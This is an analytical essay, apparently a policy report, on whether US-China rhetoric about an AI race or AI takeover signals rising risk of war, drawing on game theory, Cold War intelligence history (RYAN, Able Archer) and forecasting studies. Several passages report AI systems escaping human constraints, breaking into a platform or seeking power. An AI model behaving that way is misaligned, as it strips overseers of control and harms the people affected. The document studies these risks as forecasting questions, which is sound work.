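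In September, Trump also rejected the takeover claim, responding to a call for slower development from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. In six social media posts, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and said the country must not lose the race to China, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

These posts were mainly part of an argument among Americans. Midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Trump accused Democrats of stirring up panic. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes the race with China as one part of a story that suits Trump's instincts, along with new data centres, a rising stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. Trump insulted only American opponents of AI, whom he called traitors, and was preparing to receive Xi Jinping at the White House.

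On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super". These remarks take the danger much more seriously than calling it a hoax, and rivals who agree on shared limits are closer to a managed rivalry. But Trump was speaking to reporters after a summit he wanted to present as a success. He had not given up the race claim, and ten weeks earlier he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

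### The *Qiushi* essay

The essay in *Qiushi* appeared on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan, with no title or office given. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing wrote that no single country could handle such risks.

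This takeover claim takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing also worries about faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military software that could turn a mistake into a rapid escalation. Qing proposes that governments cooperate, beginning with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health, then building enough trust to discuss harder ones. The essay complains that "certain countries", obviously meaning the United States, impose round after round of export controls, but it does not call on China to win a race.

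The sentence is short, but it carries weight because of where it was published. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean, more loosely, a burst of intelligence. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website ran an extract that kept the warning about survival but left out the complaint about export controls, so the editors were evidently comfortable with the warning.

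Other Chinese statements from 2026 vary. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website called loss of control a real risk and blamed Washington for paying too little attention to safety. The commentator was using the takeover claim to criticise a rival. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that foreign powers could use it against social order, which is much closer to the race claim. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, said Beijing was then dismissing American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering".

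| Date | Speaker | Claim | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US congressional commission | Race | Congress |
| July 2026 | Trump on CNBC | Race | Investors and voters |
| July 2026 | Commentator on *Qiushi*'s website | Takeover, with blame for Washington | Chinese public |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Race | Chinese officials and public |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump's posts | Race, with takeover denied | Voters and the AI industry |
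| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Takeover | Party officials and foreign governments |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump after Shenzhen | Some concern about AI itself | Press |

Chen's article worries me more than the *Qiushi* essay because he runs a security service and treats AI as a weapon foreigners may use against China. But neither man threatened force, and Xi still went to Washington later that month.

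### Why belief in a decisive lead could cause a war

*Major Findings on Contemporary Great Power Competition* (Lynch, 2020), a summary of the National Defense University's findings, includes the claim mentioned earlier that war is most likely when a government sees an intolerable shift in power as permanent. Political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two rational governments might fight in that situation even though both would be better off with a deal. The rising state would like to promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

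In a simple version of his argument, a declining state and its rival dispute something worth 1 to each of them. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p* and a later war with probability *q*. War would do damage worth *c* to the declining state and *k* to its rival.

If it fights today, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, its rival could expect 1 − *q* − *k* from a later war and would refuse any settlement that gave it less. The most the declining state can hope to keep is therefore *q* + *k*. It prefers to fight now if *p* − *c* is greater than *q* + *k*, which is the same as:

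*p* − *q* > *c* + *k*

In words, the fall in its chance of winning has to exceed the combined costs of war. Take a state whose chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and divide the costs equally:

| | Combined costs of 0.2 | Combined costs of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of fighting now | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Best settlement it could keep later | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
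| Better choice | Fight now | Wait |

The fall of 0.3 is larger than 0.2 but smaller than 0.5, so only the cheaper war is worth starting.

This calculation depends on the fall that leaders expect, whether or not they are right. If they see only a one-in-three chance that the rival's AI will have this effect, the expected fall is 0.1 and they should wait even when the costs of war are low. At combined costs of 0.2, war looks better only if they think the effect is more than two-thirds likely. A growing belief in a decisive AI lead could therefore change the decision even if the technology had not changed.

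Talk of national survival also matters because the costs are measured against the value of what is at stake. If leaders come to believe they would lose their country rather than, say, some influence in Asia, the stake might be worth twice as much to them. Combined costs of 0.5 would then count as 0.25, which is less than the fall of 0.3, so the leaders would prefer to fight.

The model also suggests why nuclear weapons make such wars rare. A country's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so if war would do the two countries more combined damage than the whole stake is worth, no fall is large enough to justify an attack.

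The simple version leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that the rising state will later leave its rival all the savings from avoiding war. If it drives a harder bargain, waiting is worth less and war becomes more attractive.
- The rising state can make concessions now, while the declining state is still strong. Fearon's own model allows for this, and it makes war less likely.
- An attack may not stop the decline. Bombing data centres would not make engineers forget how to train a model.
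- A declining state has other options, such as spying, sabotage or working harder on its own AI.
- Leaders don't know these probabilities, and the two governments may estimate them very differently.

### Whether the argument fits AI

Rendall and colleagues find reasons both to doubt and to expect that a state would start a war over a rival's AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not disable a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over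 Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Fearon doubts that AI would change the balance so much. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the weaker state's chances would fall only slightly and war would remain enormously costly, so his own model would predict peace. The danger is that leaders may disagree with him. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and Lynch warns that misperceptions of power often drive policy when the balance is shifting.

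It also matters which country believes it is falling behind. When Trump says America is far ahead, he gives Washington no reason to attack first. His words might worry Beijing, though, if Chinese leaders took them as proof that their position was about to become hopeless. An American official's statement that the lead was about to disappear for good would be more alarming than a claim that America is far ahead.

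So far there is little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not what might come after it, although one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself. In January 2026, experts interviewed for *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) said the American lead was a few months. A lead that short would be decisive only if AI progress became extremely fast.

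The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat reassuring. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own. In August 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the country might start a war to "compel cooperation for peace", but the Truman administration disowned the speech. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government attacked. Countries have carried out such attacks mainly against states without nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981.

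### Tests of words as warnings

Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) tested whether language changes before wars by scoring leaders' messages in five crises for "integrative complexity", a measure of how people reason rather than what they want. A passage that recognises only one side of an issue scores 1, the lowest score. One that recognises several views scores in the middle, and one that also explains how they fit together can reach 7.

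Two of the crises ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). Messages in the crises that led to war were significantly less complex. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis neared its peak, but rose as the 1962 crisis did.

The result is interesting, but the sample is tiny. Even if the method had sorted all five crises perfectly, that would not have ruled out a high false-alarm rate, because a measure with a true rate of 40% would still classify three peaceful crises correctly about one time in five. The researchers also compared crises with other crises, so their result may help to show which crises will end in war, but not when the next crisis will begin.

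Applying the scale directly to Trump's posts would be a mistake, because much of what he writes in calm periods would score 1, just as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" would. A drop below a leader's usual score would be a better warning sign, especially in diplomatic messages. Speechwriters and translators can also change the score.

Thomas Chadefaux (2014) used a much larger sample. He searched a century of digitised newspapers for reports that mentioned a country together with words associated with tension or conflict, built a weekly risk index from them, and compared it with wars within and between states since 1900. The number of such reports rose sharply before wars. Using only information available at the time, he could predict a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence", and the index gave some warning more than a year before wars between states.

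Suppose, generously, that the index caught 85% of wars and gave a false alarm in 15% of peaceful years. A high reading would then multiply the odds of war by about 5.7, raising a yearly risk of 1.3% to about 7%, not to 85%. The index would still be one of the better signs. But newspapers report troop movements and broken-off talks as well as speeches, so an analyst who already follows the movements and talks would learn less from it.

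Paul Godwin and Alice Miller (2013) studied how Beijing warns an opponent before using force. They describe a hierarchy of official statements, in which one in the government's name ranks above one from the foreign ministry, which ranks above a spokesperson's answer to a question. A *People's Daily* editorial ranks above an ordinary commentary. As a dispute worsens, Beijing issues higher-ranking statements and makes more explicit threats.

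They found this pattern before all four major uses of force they examined: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. They also found it in two cases where China stopped short of force: the American war in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 and Taiwan's constitutional debates in 1991. Four out of four is impressive, but we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the two cases without force, because nobody has counted all the disputes in which Beijing used such language.

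The warning "don't say we didn't warn you" has not always been followed by war. *People's Daily* used it in December 1978, less than eight weeks before China invaded Vietnam. Chinese state media used it again during a 2017 border standoff with India, and *People's Daily* used it in May 2019 when it hinted that China might restrict rare earths. No war followed either time. The *Qiushi* essay is not on this ladder of warnings, because Qing neither makes demands of an opponent nor threatens to punish it.

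### Insults against a whole people

Lynch draws an easily checked distinction between sweeping abuse of a rival's population, which is the strong but lagging sign mentioned earlier, and criticism of its leaders, which is less worrying. Officials in Britain and the United States, and later in the United States and the Soviet Union, mostly limited their criticism to each other's leaders, and both rivalries ended without war between the rivals.

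The abuse tends to come after relations have already become very bad, so its absence is only slightly reassuring. Lynch reports a correlation but not the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Politicians who expect to make peace also have a reason to choose their words carefully.

None of the statements in the table attacks the other country's people. Trump aimed his September insults at Americans, and Qing criticised governments' policies. The sign would be more useful if analysts tracked senior officials and state media separately from anonymous online comments, where such abuse is common in both countries.

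### Whether race talk is only lobbying

Many people stand to gain from the claim that the US and China are in an AI race. AI companies can use it to ask for subsidies, electricity and lighter regulation, and armed forces can use it to ask for larger budgets. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta. When Jacob Helberg and his fellow commissioners made the Manhattan Project proposal, he was an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the US armed forces.

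Trump uses the claim to defend data centres against local opposition. In Fox News' *Trump warns AI race is 'biggest thing' in hundreds of years*, he argues that communities must accept them for the US to stay ahead of China. In Grabien's *Trump*, a transcript of another television clip, he says that many people suspect China of paying to promote the opposition.

Talk of takeover can be self-interested too. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". A commentary by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling that risk. It presents China's preferred language, in which AI safety is a global public good, as a challenge to Western dominance.

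A speaker's motive for making a statement weakens it as evidence of what he believes, but the statement still matters because people who don't share the motive may act on it. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians, air force officers and journalists warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The claim was useful to the air force and to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. In September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was in fact ahead.

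Kennedy expanded the American missile force anyway. Soviet leaders could see that they were badly behind, which was probably one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. A false claim about a race thus contributed to one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

The claim that AI is a race has already had some effect on policy. Helberg later joined the State Department as an under secretary. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The programme is much less than the commission asked for, since it aims to use AI in science rather than to reach general intelligence before China. Still, an official who proposes slowing AI development must now explain why China would not win as a result.

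### How reliable the words are

Some wars have followed talk that time was running out or that the nation was under threat. In December 1912 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", partly because Russia was growing stronger. In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay denying that Ukraine was a separate nation and accusing the West of turning it into a threat to Russia. He wrote under his own name and commanded the army that invaded seven months later, so his essay deserved far more weight than one by an unknown writer in a party journal.

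False alarms are much more common. Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". American leaders have made similar claims in every recent year, and no war over AI has followed. Such general claims therefore have a yearly false-alarm rate close to 100% and a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they barely change the estimated risk of war. A senior official's claim that a decisive loss was near, permanent and preventable only by force would be stronger evidence. Given the false alarms of 1950, 1964 and 1969, a likelihood ratio of about 3 seems reasonable for that kind of claim. It would raise a yearly risk of 1.3% to about 4%. The ratio is a guess, because nobody has a full list of such statements.

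The warning time varies from days to years. Moltke spoke 20 months before the First World War. On 3 October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing, but Chinese forces crossed the border 16 days later.

Leaders can easily bluff in speeches. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat declared 1971 the "year of decision" in his conflict with Israel and then did nothing, which made his later threats less believable before he attacked in 1973. Outsiders can also misunderstand a sincere statement. When Khrushchev told Western diplomats in 1956 that "we will bury you", many Americans heard a threat of war, but he later said he meant that communism would outlive capitalism. Leaders can also hide what they believe. Moltke made his remark in a closed meeting, and historians know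 of it from an admiral's diary.

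## Two attempts to combine many signs: the KGB's RYAN and the Foretell project

Most of the signs examined so far are weak on their own, so some observers have tried adding them together. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, drew up a list of 292 signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. In 2020 researchers at Georgetown University combined four measures of US-China tension into one number. They published their forecasts, so readers can check part of that number against what happened.

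### What RYAN's officers had to report

In March 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Soviet leadership that detecting an attack in time was his agency's main task. Senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941 and feared another. The detection project was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts instructions and a first list of signs to watch for.

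The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), used East European archives to reconstruct what RYAN's planners wanted to watch. The signs fell into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Officials abruptly leaving dinners at the same time; unusually full car parks; faster maintenance of nuclear missiles; protective suits for troops |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering the Soviet bloc; embassies destroying documents |
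| Civil defence | Large blood drives; spot checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to move their collections |
| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Some of these signs are sensible. Blood drives and the movement of money abroad also appear on Culver's list of preparations for an invasion of Taiwan. But a full car park outside a ministry could just mean that a budget is due. A list this long can also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose that each of the 292 signs appeared by chance in one week out of a hundred, independently of the others. Officers would see about three of them in an average week, and at least one in 95% of weeks.

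The KGB and its allies argued until 1986 about which signs to include and how much each should count. They hoped a computer would weigh all the reports fast enough to give warning. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, was doubtful because American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

The KGB also had a computer model that scored the balance of power, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Analysts fed it thousands of weighted military, economic and political figures. They set American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of that. They reportedly considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerously weak, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

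A score like that changes over years, so Soviet leaders could not use it to judge whether an attack was coming that month. But they could conclude from it that they were permanently losing ground, a belief that makes a first strike tempting. The score also depended on weights that someone in Moscow had chosen.

### How incentives filled the reports

Much of what outsiders know about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow told the London officers to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. They also had to count the lit windows in government buildings at night.

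An officer could damage his career by leaving out a sign that Moscow had asked for, but he lost nothing by sending a foolish report. Officials in Moscow therefore saw alarming reports without the officers' doubts, and asked for more. The 1990 reviewers called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". If the reviewers were right, the number of reports partly reflected how worried officials in Moscow already were.

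Many intelligence professionals in the Soviet bloc had a low opinion of RYAN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called it a "burdensome waste of time".

### Able Archer 83

NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983. Officers at headquarters rehearsed the decisions and messages required to use nuclear weapons after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The timing was bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

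Soviet forces raised their readiness at some missile sites and at air bases in East Germany and Poland. Gordievsky later said that Moscow sent a telegram on 8 or 9 November describing an alert at American bases as the possible start of a nuclear attack. On this account, Soviet leaders had come to believe, partly because of RYAN, that the exercise could be cover for a real strike.

American officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the evidence. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Leonard Perroots, a general who ran US Air Force intelligence in Europe during the exercise, disputed this in a memorandum when he retired in 1989. His complaint led to the 1990 review, which the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, obtained after a 12-year effort. The reviewers concluded that Washington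 might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger", but they found the depth of Soviet leaders' fear of the exercise itself "difficult to gauge".

Miles argues that there was no war scare at all. He makes several points:

- RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".
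- The Soviet bloc knew what NATO was doing. East German officers had the outline of the scenario in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
- The Politburo, the small group that ran the country, would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down.
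- The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. This is an odd time for frightened commanders to relax.

The last point is less certain than the others. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, which summarises the 1990 review, reports that the alert ended when the exercise did. Miles also relies partly on interviews with retired Soviet officials, who had reasons to present themselves as calm, and the KGB's archives remain mostly closed. In 2021, after his article appeared, the State Department published Perroots's memorandum, which said that Soviet air units had received orders to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

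That memorandum is evidence that something unusual happened, but it concerns what air force commanders did and offers little evidence of what the Politburo believed. Most likely, Soviet leaders never came close to ordering a strike, but some of their forces were ready enough to make an accident more dangerous than usual. RYAN probably had little effect on the leaders' decisions or the forces' readiness.

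RYAN is impossible to assess fully as a warning system because no attack came before it ended in late 1991. Every alarm it raised was therefore false, and its ability to detect a real attack was never tested.

### Foretell's four measures

Foretell was a forecasting website run by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) sets out three levels. A scenario describes the world three to seven years ahead, a predictor is a signpost that the world is moving toward that scenario, and a metric is something forecasters can quantify within about 18 months.

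The first three scenarios were for 2025. In the first, tension with China rose and the AI industry boomed; in the second, tension rose and the industry declined; in the third, tension fell and the industry boomed. "Increasing US-China tensions" was therefore a predictor of the first two. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) proposed measuring it with trade, visas, public opinion, bans on particular companies, the trade truce and territorial conflicts.

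Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, worked out a tension score from four measures that October. About 1,000 people had registered as forecasters, most of them graduate students. The score for trade in 2021 shows how the method worked:

1. A standard statistical method extended past trade figures forward and gave a trend value of about $647 billion for 2021.
2. The crowd's forecast was $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the trend.
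3. The researchers divided the gap by the trend's margin of uncertainty, $156 billion, and got 0.9.

Dividing the gap by the margin puts different measures on one scale, so a small surprise in a steady series can count as much as a large one in an erratic series. In 2019, for example, trade was $109 billion below its trend. That gap was smaller than the one the crowd expected for 2021, but the margin for 2019 was only $71 billion, so the score was 1.5.

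| Measure of rising tension | Score |
|---|---|
| Less trade in goods between the two countries | 0.9 |
| A smaller share of O visas, for people of "extraordinary ability", going to Chinese citizens | 1.1 |
| More Americans with an unfavourable view of China | 0.5 |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 |

The simple average is 0.625, or about 0.6. Page and colleagues also showed what happens if trade gets half the weight, the incursions a tenth and the other two a fifth each:

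0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77, or about 0.8

If someone thought the military measure mattered most and swapped the weights of trade and incursions, the result would be about 0.4. The choice of weights, which no data settled, can therefore double or halve the score from the same forecasts. Page and colleagues acknowledged this, and they declined to combine the predictors into a single score for each scenario because doing so would magnify the errors.

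The score of zero for incursions meant the crowd expected the existing trend to continue. If Chinese flights had been increasing by a fifth every year and kept doing so, the score would still be about zero, so a steady slide toward conflict could go unnoticed. The score also measured incursions only indirectly. Forecasters predicted how often Japanese fighters would take off to meet Chinese aircraft, which they usually do before the aircraft enter Japan's airspace.

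Averaging can also hide a serious sign. Four scores of 1 have the same average as three zeros and a 4, but an analyst should react very differently to the second set if the 4 is for mobilisation.

### How the trade forecasts turned out

The official total for US-China trade in 2021 was $657.5 billion, made up of $151.1 billion in American exports to China and $506.4 billion in imports (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services*, 2022).

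| Billions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's forecast | 491, later 506 | 505 |
| Trend | 622 | 647 |
| Recorded | 560.1 | 657.5 |
| Crowd's error | 69 too low, later 54 too low | 152.5 too low |
| Trend's error | 62 too high | about 10 too low |

For 2020, the crowd's first forecast was slightly less accurate than the trend and its later one slightly more accurate. In March 2021 CSET announced that, in early results, the crowd had outperformed projections from historical data. For 2021, however, the crowd's forecast was off by 23% and the trend by less than 2%.

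If the recorded figure replaces the crowd's forecast in the tension score, trade scores about −0.1 instead of 0.9, because it ended slightly above its trend. With the other three scores unchanged, the simple average falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The version that gives trade half the total weight falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the extra weight on trade made the score less accurate.

One question from an unusual period does not show that crowds forecast badly. The forecasters were looking more than a year ahead in the middle of a pandemic. They were also right about the larger picture. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and tension with China was high, as in the first of the three scenarios.

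### Whether trade measured tension

Trade rose by about 18% in 2021, but relations did not improve with it. American and Chinese diplomats argued on camera in Alaska that March, and in the first four days of October the PLA sent 149 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a record at the time.

The causes of the trade boom were mostly unrelated to diplomacy. Analysts cited by the South China Morning Post said that American consumers were spending again after the 2020 shutdowns and that manufacturers had restarted production. Businesses were also restocking, according to *U.S. December trade data reveals massive shortfall in China's 'Phase 1' purchases* (Lawder, 2022). Rising prices also increased the totals, which are in current dollars.

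Politics does sometimes affect trade. The fall in 2019 followed two years of new tariffs, and in 2020 China promised to buy more American goods, though it bought far fewer than promised. But a recession also cuts trade, and a recovery raises it even between hostile governments. As a sign of tension, total trade therefore has a high false-alarm rate and a low hit rate. The share of trade under new political restrictions would be a closer measure of the tension Foretell was meant to track.

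The other measures had similar problems. During the pandemic, the number of visas issued to Chinese citizens depended on whether American consulates were open. Japanese fighters took off to meet Chinese aircraft 675 times in the year to March 2020, 458 times the next year and 722 times the year after, but tension is unlikely to have fallen by a third and then risen by more than half. Public opinion, however, moved in the direction the crowd expected. In Pew Research Center surveys, 73% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2020 and 76% in 2021.

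Foretell did not estimate how much a higher tension score should raise the chance of war, and was not designed to. Even if the score measured tension perfectly, a reader who wanted a warning of war would have to supply the likelihood ratio.

### When two signs are really one

Both projects added up signs that often have the same cause. In 2020, for example, the pandemic cut both trade and visas. A single NATO exercise could produce a dozen RYAN signs, including late nights at ministries, more radio traffic and troop movements.

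The invented world from the start, where war follows 2% of years, can show the size of this problem. Suppose two signs each appear in 80% of pre-war years and 20% of the others, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and the odds of war rise from 2:98 to 32:98, a probability of about 25%. If the second sign merely repeats the first, the probability stays at about 7.5%, the same as with one sign.

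Most real pairs of signs fall in between. The partly related case below assumes that, once the first sign has appeared, the second also appears in 90% of pre-war years and 60% of other years.

| In 1,000 invented years | Independent | Partly related | Second repeats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war years with both signs | 12.8 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Other years with both signs | 39.2 | 117.6 | 196 |
| Chance of war when both appear | about 25% | about 11% | about 7.5% |

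How much the second sign adds therefore depends on how often it appears in peaceful years that already have the first. In the middle column it appears in 60% of those years, so its ratio is only 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, even though it would be 4 if nobody had seen the first sign. Independent signs are also more informative when they disagree. If only the first appears, the chance of war goes back to 2%.

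Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 led to large military exercises, broken-off talks and angry official statements within days. An analyst who treated these as three independent signs and multiplied their likelihood ratios would have counted one quarrel three times. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, however, the evidence of troop movements and the intercepted plans came from different kinds of sources, so each could confirm the other.

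Historians face the same problem with Able Archer. Miles traces the main published accounts of a near-war back to Gordievsky, who told the story to one journalist and then repeated it in three books he wrote alone or with a co-author. Later writers cited those books and one another, so a reader might count a dozen sources for a central claim that rests on roughly one.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

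In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested another way of choosing and combining signs. They applied it to a different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree arranges such events by date, branches on whether each one happens, and ends each path with a new estimate. The interviews produced 75 questions precise enough for anyone to check the answers later.

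Eight superforecasters then estimated, for each question, how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From this the researchers calculated the question's value of information, which is how much the answer should change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk on average. A question scores low if the event would change that estimate a lot but will almost certainly never happen, or if the event is likely but would barely change it.

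The measure also works for war. In the invented world, knowing whether leaders had made angry speeches would remove about 17% of the uncertainty about whether war follows, compared with about 37% for knowing whether blood supplies had moved to the coast.

For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. For later events, they were eleven times more informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because people on those sites mostly choose questions that interest them and are not looking for warning signs.

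One question was about an AI arms race. The answer would be yes if the American and Chinese governments both spent heavily on AI, shared little research and had economies of similar size, or if private investment was very high and no company dominated. A yes would have left the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk unchanged on average and raised the specialists' by about a tenth. These forecasters apparently either expected an arms race already or thought it made little difference, although many people treat one as an obvious danger sign.

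The superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of four events happening or not happening, which directly accounts for dependence between the events. Each forecaster gave every combination a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and a new estimate of the probability of extinction if that combination occurred.

| Event | Multiplies the estimated risk by |
|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online | 13.4 |
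| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make | 1.9 |
| AI kills more than a million people and governments respond badly | 23.2 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 |
| All four | 10.7 |

If the first four events were independent, their numbers would multiply to more than 1,400. Multiplying the superforecasters' main-survey estimate of about 0.25% by that would give a probability of over 350%, which is impossible. Their actual answer for all four was much lower, partly because the events overlap. An AI system that kills a million people has probably also shown other signs of being dangerous.

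The combined figure of 10.7 is lower than two of the figures for single events, although all the events together should raise concern at least as much as any one of them. The combined figure came from a survey several months later, after two people had raised their starting estimates, and the single-event figures are averages that one person could raise sharply. For the first event, one forecaster would have gone from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase, while the other seven would on average not have moved, so the average of 13.4 does not represent any forecaster's view.

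The same steps would work for a war between the United States and China. Forecasters could estimate the chance of war in the next year, then estimate it again supposing that Beijing suspended talks, held a large exercise, or did both. Their estimate for both events would show whether they treated the second as fresh evidence. But the number of combinations doubles with each added sign, so ten signs make 1,024, and nobody could fill in a tree for RYAN's 292 signs.

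A conditional tree also records only what would change forecasters' minds, and they may be wrong about what the signs mean. The first AI questions come due in 2030, and until then nobody can check whether the forecasters will revise their estimates as they said they would.
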